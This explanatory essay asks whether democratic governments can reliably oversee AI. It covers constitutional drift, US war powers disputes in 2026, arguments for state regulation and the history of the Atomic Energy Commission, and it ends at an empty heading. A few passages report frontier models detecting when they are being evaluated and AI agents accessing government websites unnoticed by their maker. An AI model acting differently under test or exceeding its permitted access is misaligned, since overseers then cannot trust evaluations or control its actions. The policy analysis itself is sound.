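# Whether democratic states can reliably oversee AI, and how governments drift from their founding constraints

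## What oversight, founding constraints and drift mean

Democratic oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the supervision of AI by elected governments, legislatures, courts and the agencies answerable to them. Much of the debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which private companies mostly build. Many people want elected governments to supervise those companies. Those governments also run armies, police forces, tax offices and welfare systems, all of which AI can strengthen. Reliable oversight therefore depends partly on whether a state keeps to its own limits when it uses AI.

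A founding constraint is a limit on government power set by a constitution or by the statute that creates a power or an agency. Examples include the protections in a bill of rights and a statutory rule that an agency may collect tax records only to assess tax. Drift is a lasting gap between what a founding constraint permits and what the government does, whether or not anyone has changed the text. For example, it is drift if the tax agency passes its records to the police for twenty years under an unaltered statute. A minister's unlawful order is not drift if a court strikes it down within a month, because the gap closes.

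A state can deal with AI as a regulator, a customer or an owner. As a regulator, it sets rules for companies, as the European Union does through its AI Act. As a customer, it buys companies' systems and uses them. As an owner, it builds and controls systems itself. The customer's role is already large. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, list allocating benefits, processing immigration claims and assessing criminal risk among the public functions that algorithmic systems perform.

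A government's roles as regulator, buyer and owner of AI systems interfere with each other. A ministry that depends on one supplier's model has a reason to write lenient rules for that supplier, or to threaten it with stricter ones to get better terms. A state that owns its systems has no outside company to inspect, so any check has to come from another part of the same state. A government may also follow the law in one role and break it in another. Companies can usually read a regulator's rules and challenge them in court, whereas a benefits claimant may never learn that a system the government bought scored her application.

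### Madison's problem

James Madison, a principal author of the United States Constitution, wrote in 1788 that power is "of an encroaching nature". The line comes from *Federalist 48*, one of a series of newspaper essays urging ratification, which the Center for the Study of the American Constitution (2023) reprints. Madison doubted that marking the boundaries of each branch on paper would hold power back, and he called such boundaries "parchment barriers". He feared the legislature most because, as the Tenth Amendment Center notes, it alone had access to the people's money. Modern worries mostly concern the executive, the branch that carries out the law, which includes the president or cabinet, the ministries, the military and the police.

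*Federalist 51* (National Constitution Center text) argues that any government of human beings must be able to control the governed, and that something must then "oblige it to control itself". Madison thought elections were the primary control but believed experience had shown the need for additional ones. He proposed giving the people in each branch both the means and a personal motive to resist the other branches, so that ambition would counteract ambition.

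A state can fail Madison's standard by being too strong or too weak. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) applies this point to artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that matches or exceeds human beings at all decision-making tasks. The paper borrows the term "narrow corridor" from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who hold that free societies survive only between a state too strong for its people and a state too weak to govern. Advanced AI could push a country out of this corridor by increasing state surveillance and control, or by giving private actors capabilities that the state cannot match. The argument is theoretical and concerns systems that did not exist when the paper was written, but it explains why simply weakening the government would not solve drift.

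### Five routes of drift

Emergency powers, which let a government act outside ordinary legal limits during a declared crisis, can outlast the crisis because offices and budgets grow up around them and a politician who proposes repeal risks being blamed for the next attack. The economic historian Robert Higgs generalized this pattern in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He argued that government expands in a crisis and contracts afterwards, but stays larger than it would have been without the crisis. He called this process a ratchet because each expansion starts from a higher level. Crises change attitudes as well as institutions, since people who have lived under wartime controls come to find them normal. His evidence came from American history, mainly the two world wars and the Depression. The theory is hard to test because nobody can observe how government would have grown without the crisis,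 and governments also grow because populations age and voters want services.

Governments also drift from their founding constraints when their lawyers interpret a legal text to permit what the executive already wants to do. When the lawyers keep that interpretation secret, nobody outside the government can contest it. Secret court opinions shaped part of the law on Section 702 surveillance, under which American agencies intercept foreigners' communications.

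Legislatures also lose power through inaction. Members complain without holding a vote, or vote without enforcing the result, and others later cite the years of inaction as evidence that they agreed. *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), by the legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes, argues that this happens because a member's career depends far more on party than on branch, so legislators check a president of the other party more than one of their own. Madison relied on members of Congress to defend its powers against the president, but much of that rivalry disappears when one party controls both branches. The effect is stronger when parties are more disciplined, and American parties were less disciplined for much of the twentieth century than they are now. If the argument is right, the strength of oversight changes with election results, regardless of what the executive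 does.

A governing majority can capture courts and watchdogs through steps that are each lawful when taken. It can lower judges' retirement age, rewrite the appointment rules and fill the vacancies, as Hungary's majority did after 2010. The court keeps operating but seldom rules against the government.

The last route is delegation to bodies or machines that nobody checks. A legislature gives a power to an agency, the agency hires a contractor, and the contractor's software makes the decision. Mei and Broyde call these decisions "acts of rule" and argue that governments routinely deploy the software without legislative authorisation or public deliberation. Their claim is sweeping, and practice surely varies between countries. But officials can take this route without secrecy or bad intent, by treating the purchase of a system as an administrative matter.

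### A worked example: the power to declare war

Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power "to declare War". The 1787 draft said "make war", but Madison and Elbridge Gerry proposed "declare" so that a president could still repel sudden attacks. The U.S. Senate's *About Declarations of War by Congress* lists 11 occasions on which Congress has declared war. On the last, 5 June 1942, Congress declared war on Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria and directed the president to use the country's entire forces (U.S. Congress, 1942). Congress has since passed narrower authorisations for the use of force, and presidents have sometimes fought without either, as Harry Truman did in Korea.

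Congress tried to close the gap with the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which it passed over Richard Nixon's veto. CBS News' *As Iran war nears key 60-day deadline, Congress and Trump face choices* explains that the president must notify Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and withdraw them within 60 days unless Congress has declared war or authorised force. He may take 30 more days, but only to bring the troops out safely. Presidents of both parties have read these terms loosely. In 2011, after its air campaign in Libya had passed the sixtieth day, Barack Obama's administration told Congress that the campaign did not amount to "hostilities".

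Two operations in 2026 tested what remained of the constraint. On 3 January American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. AP's *Trump administration lawyers blessed US operation to remove Maduro from power* (2026) reports that Justice Department lawyers had written on 23 December that the operation would "not rise to the level of war in the constitutional sense". Just Security's *Congress, the President, and the Use of Military Force in Venezuela* describes the executive's test, which depends on whether an important national interest is at stake and whether the expected "nature, scope, and duration" of the fighting falls short of war. Executive officials devised that test, applied it to their own plan, and released a heavily redacted version of the result ten days after the raid. On 14 January the Senate blocked a resolution against further action after two Republicans switched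 sides and Vice President JD Vance broke the tie. Truthout's *With Tie-Breaking Vote From Vance, Senate Kills Venezuela War Powers Resolution* (2026) reports that one of the two, Todd Young, cited an assurance that the administration would ask Congress before any major operation in Venezuela.

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February, again without authorisation from Congress. President Trump notified Congress on 2 March, so the statute's 60-day limit expired on 1 May. On 30 April, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that a ceasefire "pauses or stops" the clock. *Trump is supposed to get Congress’ approval when the Iran war hits* (Rimmer, 2026) reports this claim and the doubts of Thom Tillis, a Republican senator. The statute has no provision for a pause. Trump then declared the hostilities "terminated", although attacks and a blockade of Iranian ports continued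 (The Standard, *Congress backed an Iran war powers resolution. Now what?*).

In June both chambers, under Republican control, directed Trump to withdraw from the war with Iran. *Congress Must Sue Trump to End Illegal Iran War*, by NIAC Action, an advocacy group that later sued the president, gives the votes as 215 to 208 in the House and 50 to 48 in the Senate. It was the first such resolution to pass both chambers. Trump ignored it, according to Murray's *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump’s war in Iran*. He argued that it had no legal force because Congress had used a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature. The 1973 War Powers Resolution provides for that procedure, but administrations of both parties have called it unconstitutional, and in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a similar device, the legislative veto, in *INS v. Chadha*.

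The Senate rejected another concurrent resolution on 19 November, after an election in which voters had punished the president's party. CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate* gives the vote as 48 to 51, with three Republicans in favour and one Democrat against. This is close to the party split Levinson and Pildes would predict. The June vote fits their argument less well, since four Republican senators voted against their own party's president and carried the measure.

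Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with 56 senators and a projected 258 representatives, according to figures in Outlook India's *Senate Blocks Iran War Powers Resolution 51-48*. A measure that clearly bound the president would need either his signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto, which means 67 senators and 290 representatives if all of them vote. Anderson (2026) concludes in *Congress’s Options for Ending the Iran War* that freestanding legislation will stay vulnerable to a veto throughout the next Congress. The burden has therefore shifted from the president, who under Article I needs a majority in each chamber to begin a war, to his opponents, who in 2026 need two-thirds of each chamber to end it.

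Congress or the courts could also stop him, though neither is certain to. Congress can refuse money, and Murray reports that Senator Tim Kaine and his colleagues are considering conditions on a government funding bill. Courts could rule against him, but they have usually dismissed war powers suits, either because the plaintiffs could not show a concrete injury of their own or because the judges thought the elected branches should decide the question. Scripps News' *Iranian-American group sues Trump, claiming Iran war is unconstitutional without Congressional approval* describes a suit from September in which the group tries to show such an injury by citing harm to its members' relatives in Iran. The plaintiffs have since asked for an expedited ruling.

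### Drift and legitimate change

Not every departure from an old understanding is drift. Americans can amend their Constitution with the votes of two-thirds of each chamber of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Courts can reinterpret it openly, as the Supreme Court did in 1954 when it held segregated schools unconstitutional in *Brown v. Board of Education*. The justices heard both sides and published their reasons, and opponents of the ruling could still seek an amendment. In both cases, people with recognised authority make the change in public, and others have a chance to prevent or reverse it.

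The line is disputed because lawyers treat practice as evidence of what a constitution means. Justice Felix Frankfurter argued in 1952 that a long executive practice, known to Congress and never questioned, could count as a gloss on the president's powers. People who accept this argument think decades of undeclared wars have shown what Article I permits, and that each new one adds to the precedent. Others see those decades as drift and argue that Congress cannot give away by silence a power the text assigns to it. Even people who accept the executive's test disagree about how much it covers. Just Security cites Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith on how expansive the idea of a "national interest" has become, and Marty Lederman for the view that it should cover only the significant interests that historically supported unilateral action.

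Formal amendment does not settle every case either. A party with a large enough majority can use the prescribed amendment procedure to remove the limits on itself. Its defenders will say that it followed the procedure, and critics will answer that the procedure exists to secure consent from beyond one party.

Many of the cases can be sorted by whether the government disclosed its legal interpretation before it acted, and whether anyone outside the executive could have rejected that interpretation. The government did not disclose the Venezuela opinion before it acted, and given how courts treat such disputes, it was nearly impossible for anyone outside the executive to reject it.

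### Four tests of reliable oversight

Each route of drift defeats an overseer in a different way, and four tests follow.

1. The overseer has the information. For AI this includes what a system can do, which agencies use it, and for what. A legislature cannot contest a legal opinion it has not seen or question a system it has never heard of.

2. The overseer has the authority to act, and the people it oversees accept that authority. Congress knew about the Iran war within days and voted on it again and again. It lacked an instrument, short of a law passed over a veto or a refusal of funds, that the president would treat as binding.

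3. The overseer must itself obey the law. An agency that could inspect every AI company and answered to no court would pass the first two tests easily, and it would be the danger Madison described.

4. The first three conditions survive a change of government. The assurance that Senator Young accepted in January binds nobody who takes office later, and a committee that questions only the other party's president fails here too.

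The fourth test can conflict with democratic control. If incoming presidents cannot dismiss an agency's heads, the agency will keep its character through several elections, but voters will also find it harder to change.

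## The arguments for placing AI oversight in democratic government

In principle, an overseer that isn't a government could pass all four tests, perhaps a company's safety board, a private auditor or an international inspectorate. People who want elected governments to supervise frontier AI therefore need reasons to prefer governments, and they commonly give five. Someone can reject any one of these arguments and still accept the others, and they justify different amounts of state power.

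### People should have a say in decisions that bind them

This argument starts from the principle that people bound by a decision should have a say in it. Its factual premise is that a few companies make decisions about frontier AI that bind nearly everyone. *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026) cites a Stanford University count in which industry produced more than 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2025. The conclusion is that bodies answerable to the public should make the main decisions.

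In *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, Lazar and Pascal (2024) apply this to whether anyone should build artificial general intelligence. They argue that a board of directors cannot represent everyone whose life the technology would change, and that societies have held back technologies before, such as human cloning. Some companies do consult the public. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* describes how Anthropic helped convene about 1,000 Americans to revise the "constitution", or document of principles, that guides the behaviour of its Claude models. Lazar and Pascal answer that giving input is different from having control, because the company still chooses the questions and decides what to do with the replies. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) adds that Anthropic's openness about its principles does not mean the public has authorised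 them.

No electorate contains everyone bound by its decisions. American voters are about 3 percent of the world's people, and people not yet born cannot vote. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes this objection to national AI projects, in which one country would make decisions that could affect all of humanity. Defenders of democratic oversight can reply that a company's shareholders represent foreigners and future people even less, and that an electorate can bind itself by treaty. According to the same paper, a project run by several allied democracies would probably face fewer doubts about its legitimacy. Future people have weaker protection. Wales, for example, has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, but the office mostly advises. The reply therefore shows that elected governments come closer than companies to representing everyone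 bound by their decisions, but not that they fully do so.

The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence* objects that democratic control forces one answer on everyone, whereas markets and civil society let individuals decide for themselves. That is a good reason to leave many uses of AI, such as writing letters with a chatbot, to private choice. The argument is weaker for the release of a dangerous model, because nobody can opt out of an epidemic that the model helped someone start.

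### Only states can compel

A supervisor sometimes needs to demand documents from an unwilling company, stop a training run or cut off the supply of chips. Under the rule of law, only the state may do these things by force, so oversight of unwilling companies has to rest on state power. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy argued along these lines around the time of the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, listing powers that parliaments could use, including licensing developers, summoning their executives and requesting records on security. Some legislators now want to go further. In November 2026, Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

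Investors and large customers have some leverage too, but a company can refuse their terms and look for other investors and customers. A government body without legal powers has little more leverage. The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, but it cannot block a release it considers unsafe or compel a company to hand over a model. The argument therefore supports legislation rather than government interest alone.

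Critics object that officials move slowly and cannot judge systems they do not understand. Obsolete reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he had not yet given legislatures a part in writing Claude's constitution because they are slow. The philosophical version of the objection concerns capability asymmetry, the gap between what a system can do and what its overseers can evaluate.

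Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume a rough parity of mind between those who govern and those they govern. He tests an imagined case, a superintelligent AI with a limited governing role, on six requirements:

- legitimacy: the people bound by decisions can follow and accept the reasons for them
- accountability: someone can obtain information, demand explanations and impose consequences
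- corrigibility: someone can correct the system or shut it down
- non-domination: the people affected can contest what it does to them
- subsidiarity: the lowest level of government able to decide does so
- resilience: the arrangement survives when a part of it fails

The imagined AI fails four of the six criteria, and Rost thinks better institutions could fix only the failures of subsidiarity and resilience. He expects legitimacy, accountability and non-domination to weaken together, since all three require overseers who can evaluate the AI for themselves. By contrast, legislators can hold an opaque central bank accountable because they can judge its results.

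Rost considers the objection that any superhuman ruler is bound to fail standards taken from democratic theory. He answers that the same standards gave mixed results when he applied them to existing institutions, which shows that they distinguish between cases. But his case is a hypothetical one in which a single AI governs. A regulator supervising a company's model has an easier task, because people still hold the authority.

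In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) asks the same six questions about each of the existing arrangements he examines and rates the answers strong, adequate, strained or failing. He mentions the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, as a model that others propose to copy for AI.

| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Non-domination | Accountability | Corrigibility | Resilience | Subsidiarity |
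|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software in US courts | Strained | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), AI medical devices | Adequate | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Strained | Adequate |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate |
| IAEA inspections | Adequate | Strained | Strong | Strained | Adequate | Strong |
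| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strained | Adequate |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing | Strained |

Rost's explanation is that secrecy becomes a different kind of problem as systems grow more capable. A court could learn how sentencing software works if the vendor had to disclose it. Disclosure helps less with a frontier model that can detect when it is being tested. Rost cites research in which models detected evaluations with nearly 80 percent accuracy, and he concludes that even full access to a model may not show how it will behave in use.

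Rost acknowledges that one analyst made all 36 ratings and that six cases cannot show whether oversight fails because the systems are more capable or because the institutions are newer and weaker. The voluntary commitments, for example, lack the FDA's statutory powers and century of practice. The apparent trend also depends heavily on the voluntary commitments. At least one rating looks generous. Rost's test for corrigibility is whether external mechanisms can halt a system, and none can under the voluntary commitments, yet he rates them "strained" because companies can correct their own models. He concedes that a reviewer could call this a failure.

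The papers also contain the best reply to the expertise objection, which is that a regulator can order a company to shut a system down without understanding how it works inside. Rost finds that corrigibility depends more on the design of institutions than on the capability of the AI. The regulator still has to know when to give the order, though. A legislature can make this easier by requiring developers to prove a system safe before release, as the FDA does with drugs. A regulator who doesn't understand the system would then delay its release instead of allowing it. But this requirement doesn't make oversight faster, and a developer's proof means little if the model behaves differently when it is being tested.

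### Companies do not pay for all the damage they risk

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company expects to earn $20 billion from a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so releasing the model is a bad bargain for the world. But if the company is worth $1 trillion, it can lose at most that much, so its own expected loss is $10 billion and it expects to profit from releasing the model.

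The general argument is that people take too much risk when they bear only part of the possible losses. AI companies keep the profits from a risky release but would leave most of the losses from a serious accident to others, so on this view someone outside the company must limit the risk or charge for it. Economists have reasoned this way about pollution since Arthur Pigou in the 1920s, and in 1986 Steven Shavell analysed the case of a wrongdoer too poor to pay for the harm, which he called the judgment-proof problem. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) applies a political version of the argument to AI. He expects a repeat of the 2008 financial crisis, in which taxpayers rescued banks while the people who had caused the damage escaped responsibility.

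The usual objection to government oversight of AI is that the industry will capture its regulator, so that the agency ends up serving the companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) holds that AI regulation is prone to capture because the technology changes fast, companies know far more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Capture need not involve bribes. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that officials find it hard not to defer to the expertise of the firms they regulate.

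Adam Thierer cites the Civil Aeronautics Board as a historical example in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The board controlled which routes American airlines could fly. Alfred Kahn, the economist President Carter appointed to run it, concluded that the board was so captured that only abolishing it would help passengers, and he worked with Congress to dismantle it.

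The example also supports democratic oversight, because elected politicians recognised the board's capture and ended it, although they took about four decades. They kept the separate agency that regulates aviation safety. The board had done its damage by controlling competition, so a legislature worried about capture has reason to give an AI regulator power over safety and none over prices or entry. That separation is hard to maintain for AI, because an expensive safety test also keeps small competitors out. A tax or strict liability gives officials fewer favours to trade, but a tax requires someone to price the risk, and liability deters a company less when it could not pay the full damages (the judgment-proof problem).

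### Voters can dismiss a government

Citizens should be able to remove people who hold great power over them. Voters can remove a government at the next election, but they cannot remove a chief executive, and at some companies even the shareholders cannot. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls a majority of the votes at Meta. The final say over powerful AI should therefore lie with officials whom voters can dismiss. Lazar and Pascal rely on this reasoning when they contrast corporate boards with representative government, and it also underlies Obsolete's complaint that nobody voted for artificial general intelligence.

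Defenders of markets say that customers vote by staying with a product or leaving it, which The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* calls an "implicit vote." This works when a chatbot irritates its users, but it doesn't help a person whose landlord screens tenants with the chatbot, or anyone else harmed by another person's use of it. Elections are also imprecise, since a voter who dislikes a government's AI policy may like its tax policy.

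A more serious objection is that a government with advanced AI might become impossible to remove from power. States already have a monopoly on legitimate force, and the extreme case is a coup in which AI replaces soldiers who might have refused to take part. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Misalignment by design* argues that AI makes it far cheaper to monitor and classify people, and that a government empowered by AI is a greater danger than AI itself. Worstall, in *Would you prefer the money-crazed or the power-mad?*, would rather leave the power with businesspeople, who he thinks can be satisfied with money, than with officials who want to regulate every detail of other people's lives. Even Amodei, who favours democratic oversight, told CBS in September 2026 that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company.

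The reply is that private ownership does not keep AI away from the state, since a government can buy AI from companies it does not regulate. Companies could also come to rival the state, as the narrow-corridor argument warned. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that central control may be crucial to preserving the state's monopoly on violence. These points answer Worstall better than they answer the Competitive Enterprise Institute, because they show that leaving companies alone would not restrain the state but do not show what would. The objection is still a reason not to let the same officials both supervise frontier AI and use it. Voters' ability to dismiss a government depends on courts, election officials and soldiers who do not take orders from it about whether it stays in power, so this argument presupposes the constraints that drift erodes.

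### Only states can make agreements with other states

If one country restrains its developers, the work may move elsewhere. Preventing that requires an agreement between states, because only states can bind everyone in their territory and admit outside inspectors to check compliance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes institutions modelled on the nuclear inspectorate (the IAEA) and the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Amodei told CBS that he could imagine "some kind of joint governance" by elected governments, though he thought it would take years.

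States tend to exempt themselves from the rules they make. GIS Reports' *The many dangers of AI in state hands* argues that politicians can exempt the government from laws that bind citizens and companies, and that governments rarely give up new tools of control. Veitch points to the EU AI Act, which excludes military, defence and national security uses. A treaty with similar exclusions could restrict companies worldwide without limiting any military's use of AI.

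But governments have sometimes accepted limits on their own forces. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. Each government had a rival with a motive to check it, whereas citizens seldom have the means to check their own government's forces. The agreement lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating. It also covered objects that inspectors could count. Testers can show that an AI model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one, and Rost regards this as the main obstacle to an IAEA for AI. Inspectors could count chips and data centres, but they would learn much less about how a country uses its computing power than about how much it has.

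### The claim that democracies cannot constrain AI

Veitch, a legal theorist at the University of Hong Kong, thinks all of these arguments mistakenly assume that the law can control AI if a legitimate authority applies it. He accepts that companies currently operate within the law, often through loopholes, and calls this stage "venture legalism". He expects a further stage of "a-legality", in which AI agents act in ways that the law cannot classify as legal or illegal.

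He argues that law guides behaviour by addressing persons and threatening them with sanctions. An autonomous agent is not a legal person, does not fear prison and can copy itself across borders, so he thinks law would not influence it. Authoritarian governments would do no better, because an agent feels neither fear nor loyalty to a party. Democracies have a further weakness, because their constitutions protect private property from majorities. He therefore sees their failure to restrain economic power as an intended result of their design.

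The horse is a poor comparison because courts have always dealt with dangerous animals by holding their owners liable, and they can do the same with the companies that train and run AI agents. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, recounts how OpenAI's agents accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates capital markets, without the company noticing at the time. That supports Veitch's claim that the makers of these systems can lose track of them. But OpenAI still had an address, employees and bank accounts that a court could reach. Veitch's argument is stronger for agents that run on decentralised networks and hold their own funds, because a court may find no owner.

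The argument from property would also imply that democracies cannot regulate other private industries, yet capitalist democracies ban drugs, close unsafe factories and license nuclear plants without abolishing private property. Veitch might answer that AI companies are richer, more mobile and more useful to governments than any of those industries. That is plausible, but it would make oversight hard rather than impossible. He proposes no institution and calls instead for new political imagination.

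### Companies, private bodies and international institutions

The alternatives to state oversight have to pass the same four tests: information, authority, obedience to law and survival through a change of government.

Companies know the most about their AI systems because they built them, and they can halt their own models within minutes, but they have no authority over each other. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) observes that an agreement among the frontier laboratories does not bind them, and Görgen notes that the White House Accord, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, names no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. Companies must obey ordinary law, but they do not owe the public the duties of a legislature when they write rules for their models. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls this public authority without public authorisation and recommends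 binding legal limits on such rulebooks, with ways for affected people to contest them. Private commitments survive the fall of a government, but management can drop them at any time. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in 2025, for example, no outside body could demand a justification.

One compromise is to have independent private bodies oversee AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that the government license private organisations to certify developers that choose to join, and give those developers some protection from lawsuits in return. Such bodies could hire specialists faster than a ministry. Their authority would still come from the state, which grants the licences and the legal protection. Their independence would depend on who pays them. Before 2008, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their securities, and the agencies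 gave top grades to many securities that later collapsed. Private certifiers might survive a change of government better than a ministry would, provided the new government kept their licences in place.

International institutions have the widest reach and best answer the complaint about foreigners, but they can learn and do only what states permit. Any party may leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 90 days' notice, as North Korea did in 2003, and a permanent member of the Security Council can veto action against an ally. The treaty also does poorly on the test of obeying one's own rules, because it lets five states keep nuclear weapons that it forbids to others. Even so, the IAEA's inspections have continued for more than five decades, through changes of government across the world. The network of national AI institutes has been more fragile, and Rost reports that the United States withdrew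 from its joint testing. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) adds that a few firms control the computing power and the models, and it cites a document in which states merely "called on" companies to respect human rights.

State regulation rates highest in Rost's comparison when a statute backs it and an established agency enforces it. The FDA mostly reviews narrow devices, many of them for reading medical scans, so its record may not carry over to frontier models. But each alternative depends on a state for the power to compel, so private certifiers and international inspectors are more plausible as additions to democratic oversight than as replacements for it.

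### Regulation or ownership

The arguments from compulsion and from uncompensated damage support regulation, not public ownership. A government that can inspect a company and halt its work does not need to own it. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that states have eventually taken control of the strategic uses of every important technology with both civilian and military applications, by various routes and without owning the underlying science. Public ownership also does not remove the incentive to leave damage to others, and people harmed by a public agency may find it harder to sue because governments have legal immunities that companies lack.

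The argument that people should have a say in AI can extend to public ownership, because an owner sets the agenda and a regulator mostly reacts to it. Lazar and Pascal favour a well-funded public alternative alongside private research. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government own half of the large AI companies. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) proposes treating computing power and models as shared infrastructure under a federation of cooperatives, but concedes that this moves the risk of capture to whoever writes the rules for allocating them.

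Voters' power to dismiss officials also seems to favour public ownership, since voters could then replace the people in charge of the systems. But this is the riskiest argument for public ownership, because the officials voters might want to dismiss would control the most powerful means of staying in office. The argument from agreements is ambiguous, because a state can make direct promises about systems it owns, but a national project may also be an attempt to defeat its rivals. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* links such projects to the pursuit of decisive strategic advantage. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which plans for a government-run project, warns that a careless one could damage national security more than leaving development in private hands would.

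Thierer argues against government ownership in any form in an essay for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He rejects both "hard" nationalisation and "soft" versions, such as equity stakes or profit-sharing, which Trump administration officials had reportedly discussed with AI companies. He says officials would pick winners and firms would compete for political favour instead of customers. He also expects innovation to slow, shrinking America's lead over other countries. He worries most about speech, since decisions about what a model may say would become political. He writes that the administration used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, which he takes as evidence that even a partial stake gives control. He accepts taxes and regulations that apply generally.

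Thierer's steel example supports his claim about ownership, but his evidence on speech concerns regulation. He describes how Brendan Carr, chair of the Federal Communications Commission, threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. The government owns none of those broadcasters. Carr had leverage because he had discretion over a permit they needed to operate. A licence for training frontier models would give an official the same leverage unless the statute fixed the grounds for refusing it and a court could review the refusal.

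## Civilian control of atomic energy in the United States, 1946 to 1974

The United States has already put one dangerous new technology under public ownership. In 1946 Congress transferred atomic energy from the army to a civilian commission, which owned the nuclear material, built the bombs and later regulated private reactors. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. Its record is the main precedent for putting AI under elected government, and several of its failures came from the laws that defined its duties.

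### Soldiers or civilians

The army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and War Department advisers drafted a bill that would preserve the army's influence in peacetime. The May-Johnson bill, as it became known, reached Congress on 3 October 1945 with President Harry Truman's support. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the bill would have put a powerful administrator and deputy in charge of atomic energy and, in some circumstances, let the president appoint military officers to both posts. Representative Andrew May, one of the bill's sponsors, at first allowed only one day of hearings.

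The scientists who had built the bomb disagreed about the bill. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence found it acceptable, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the Atomic Archive website. Scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge petitioned against it. They warned that the new commission would be "virtually immune from outside criticism or review", because it could use its security rules to hide whatever its critics wanted to discuss.

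*December 1945* (Garisto, 2021) describes how scientists at the four main Manhattan Project sites agreed to send colleagues to Washington to meet senators three times a week. The scientists founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, with a small office and one secretary, and won the support of unions, farmers and women's clubs. Truman dropped the May-Johnson bill before the end of November, and Senator Brien McMahon introduced a civilian alternative on 20 December.

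After a spy scandal in February 1946, Congress toughened the secrecy rules in McMahon's bill, which became law that August. Congress also added a Military Liaison Committee, which could take disputes with the commission to the president through the service secretaries. The museum's account says the scientists won looser restrictions on sharing knowledge, but these were looser only than what the army had wanted. President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* is closer to the text of the law in saying that late changes defeated some of the scientists' goals.

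### What the 1946 act created

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* established an Atomic Energy Commission of five full-time members. The president appointed them with the Senate's consent, eventually for staggered five-year terms, and could remove a member for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Lawyers usually read such a list as ruling out dismissal over policy disagreements.

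The commission owned all the fissionable material in the country, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, and every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. Laboratories and hospitals could borrow material, and the commission had to take it back from anyone who ignored its safety rules.

Under the 1946 act, "restricted data" was secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thought of it, until the commission decided that publication was safe. The term covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it to generate power. Other documents are ordinarily not secret until an official classifies them, whereas lawyers came to call restricted data "born secret". Anyone who disclosed restricted data in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

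Congress assigned its share of the oversight to a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of nine senators and nine representatives. No more than five members from each chamber could belong to the same party. Every bill on atomic energy went to this committee, and the commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed". The act also required the president to approve bomb production at least once a year, and it let courts review the commission's decisions. The commission could not license a civilian use until a report on its likely effects had been before Congress for 90 days in session.

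On paper, this design does well on all four tests of reliable oversight. The overseers had the information and the authority they needed, they answered to courts, and their staggered terms gave the commission continuity across elections.

Civilian custody of the weapons weakened first. President and the Bomb reports that under Truman the commission held almost the entire stockpile, because officials feared that the military might use the bombs prematurely. From Eisenhower's presidency onwards, the military held nearly every weapon. The transfer was legal, because the act let the president order weapons delivered to the armed forces "from time to time", so it was not drift in the strict sense. But civilian control of the bomb came to depend on the president alone, whose permission the military still needed to use it.

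### Promoter and regulator

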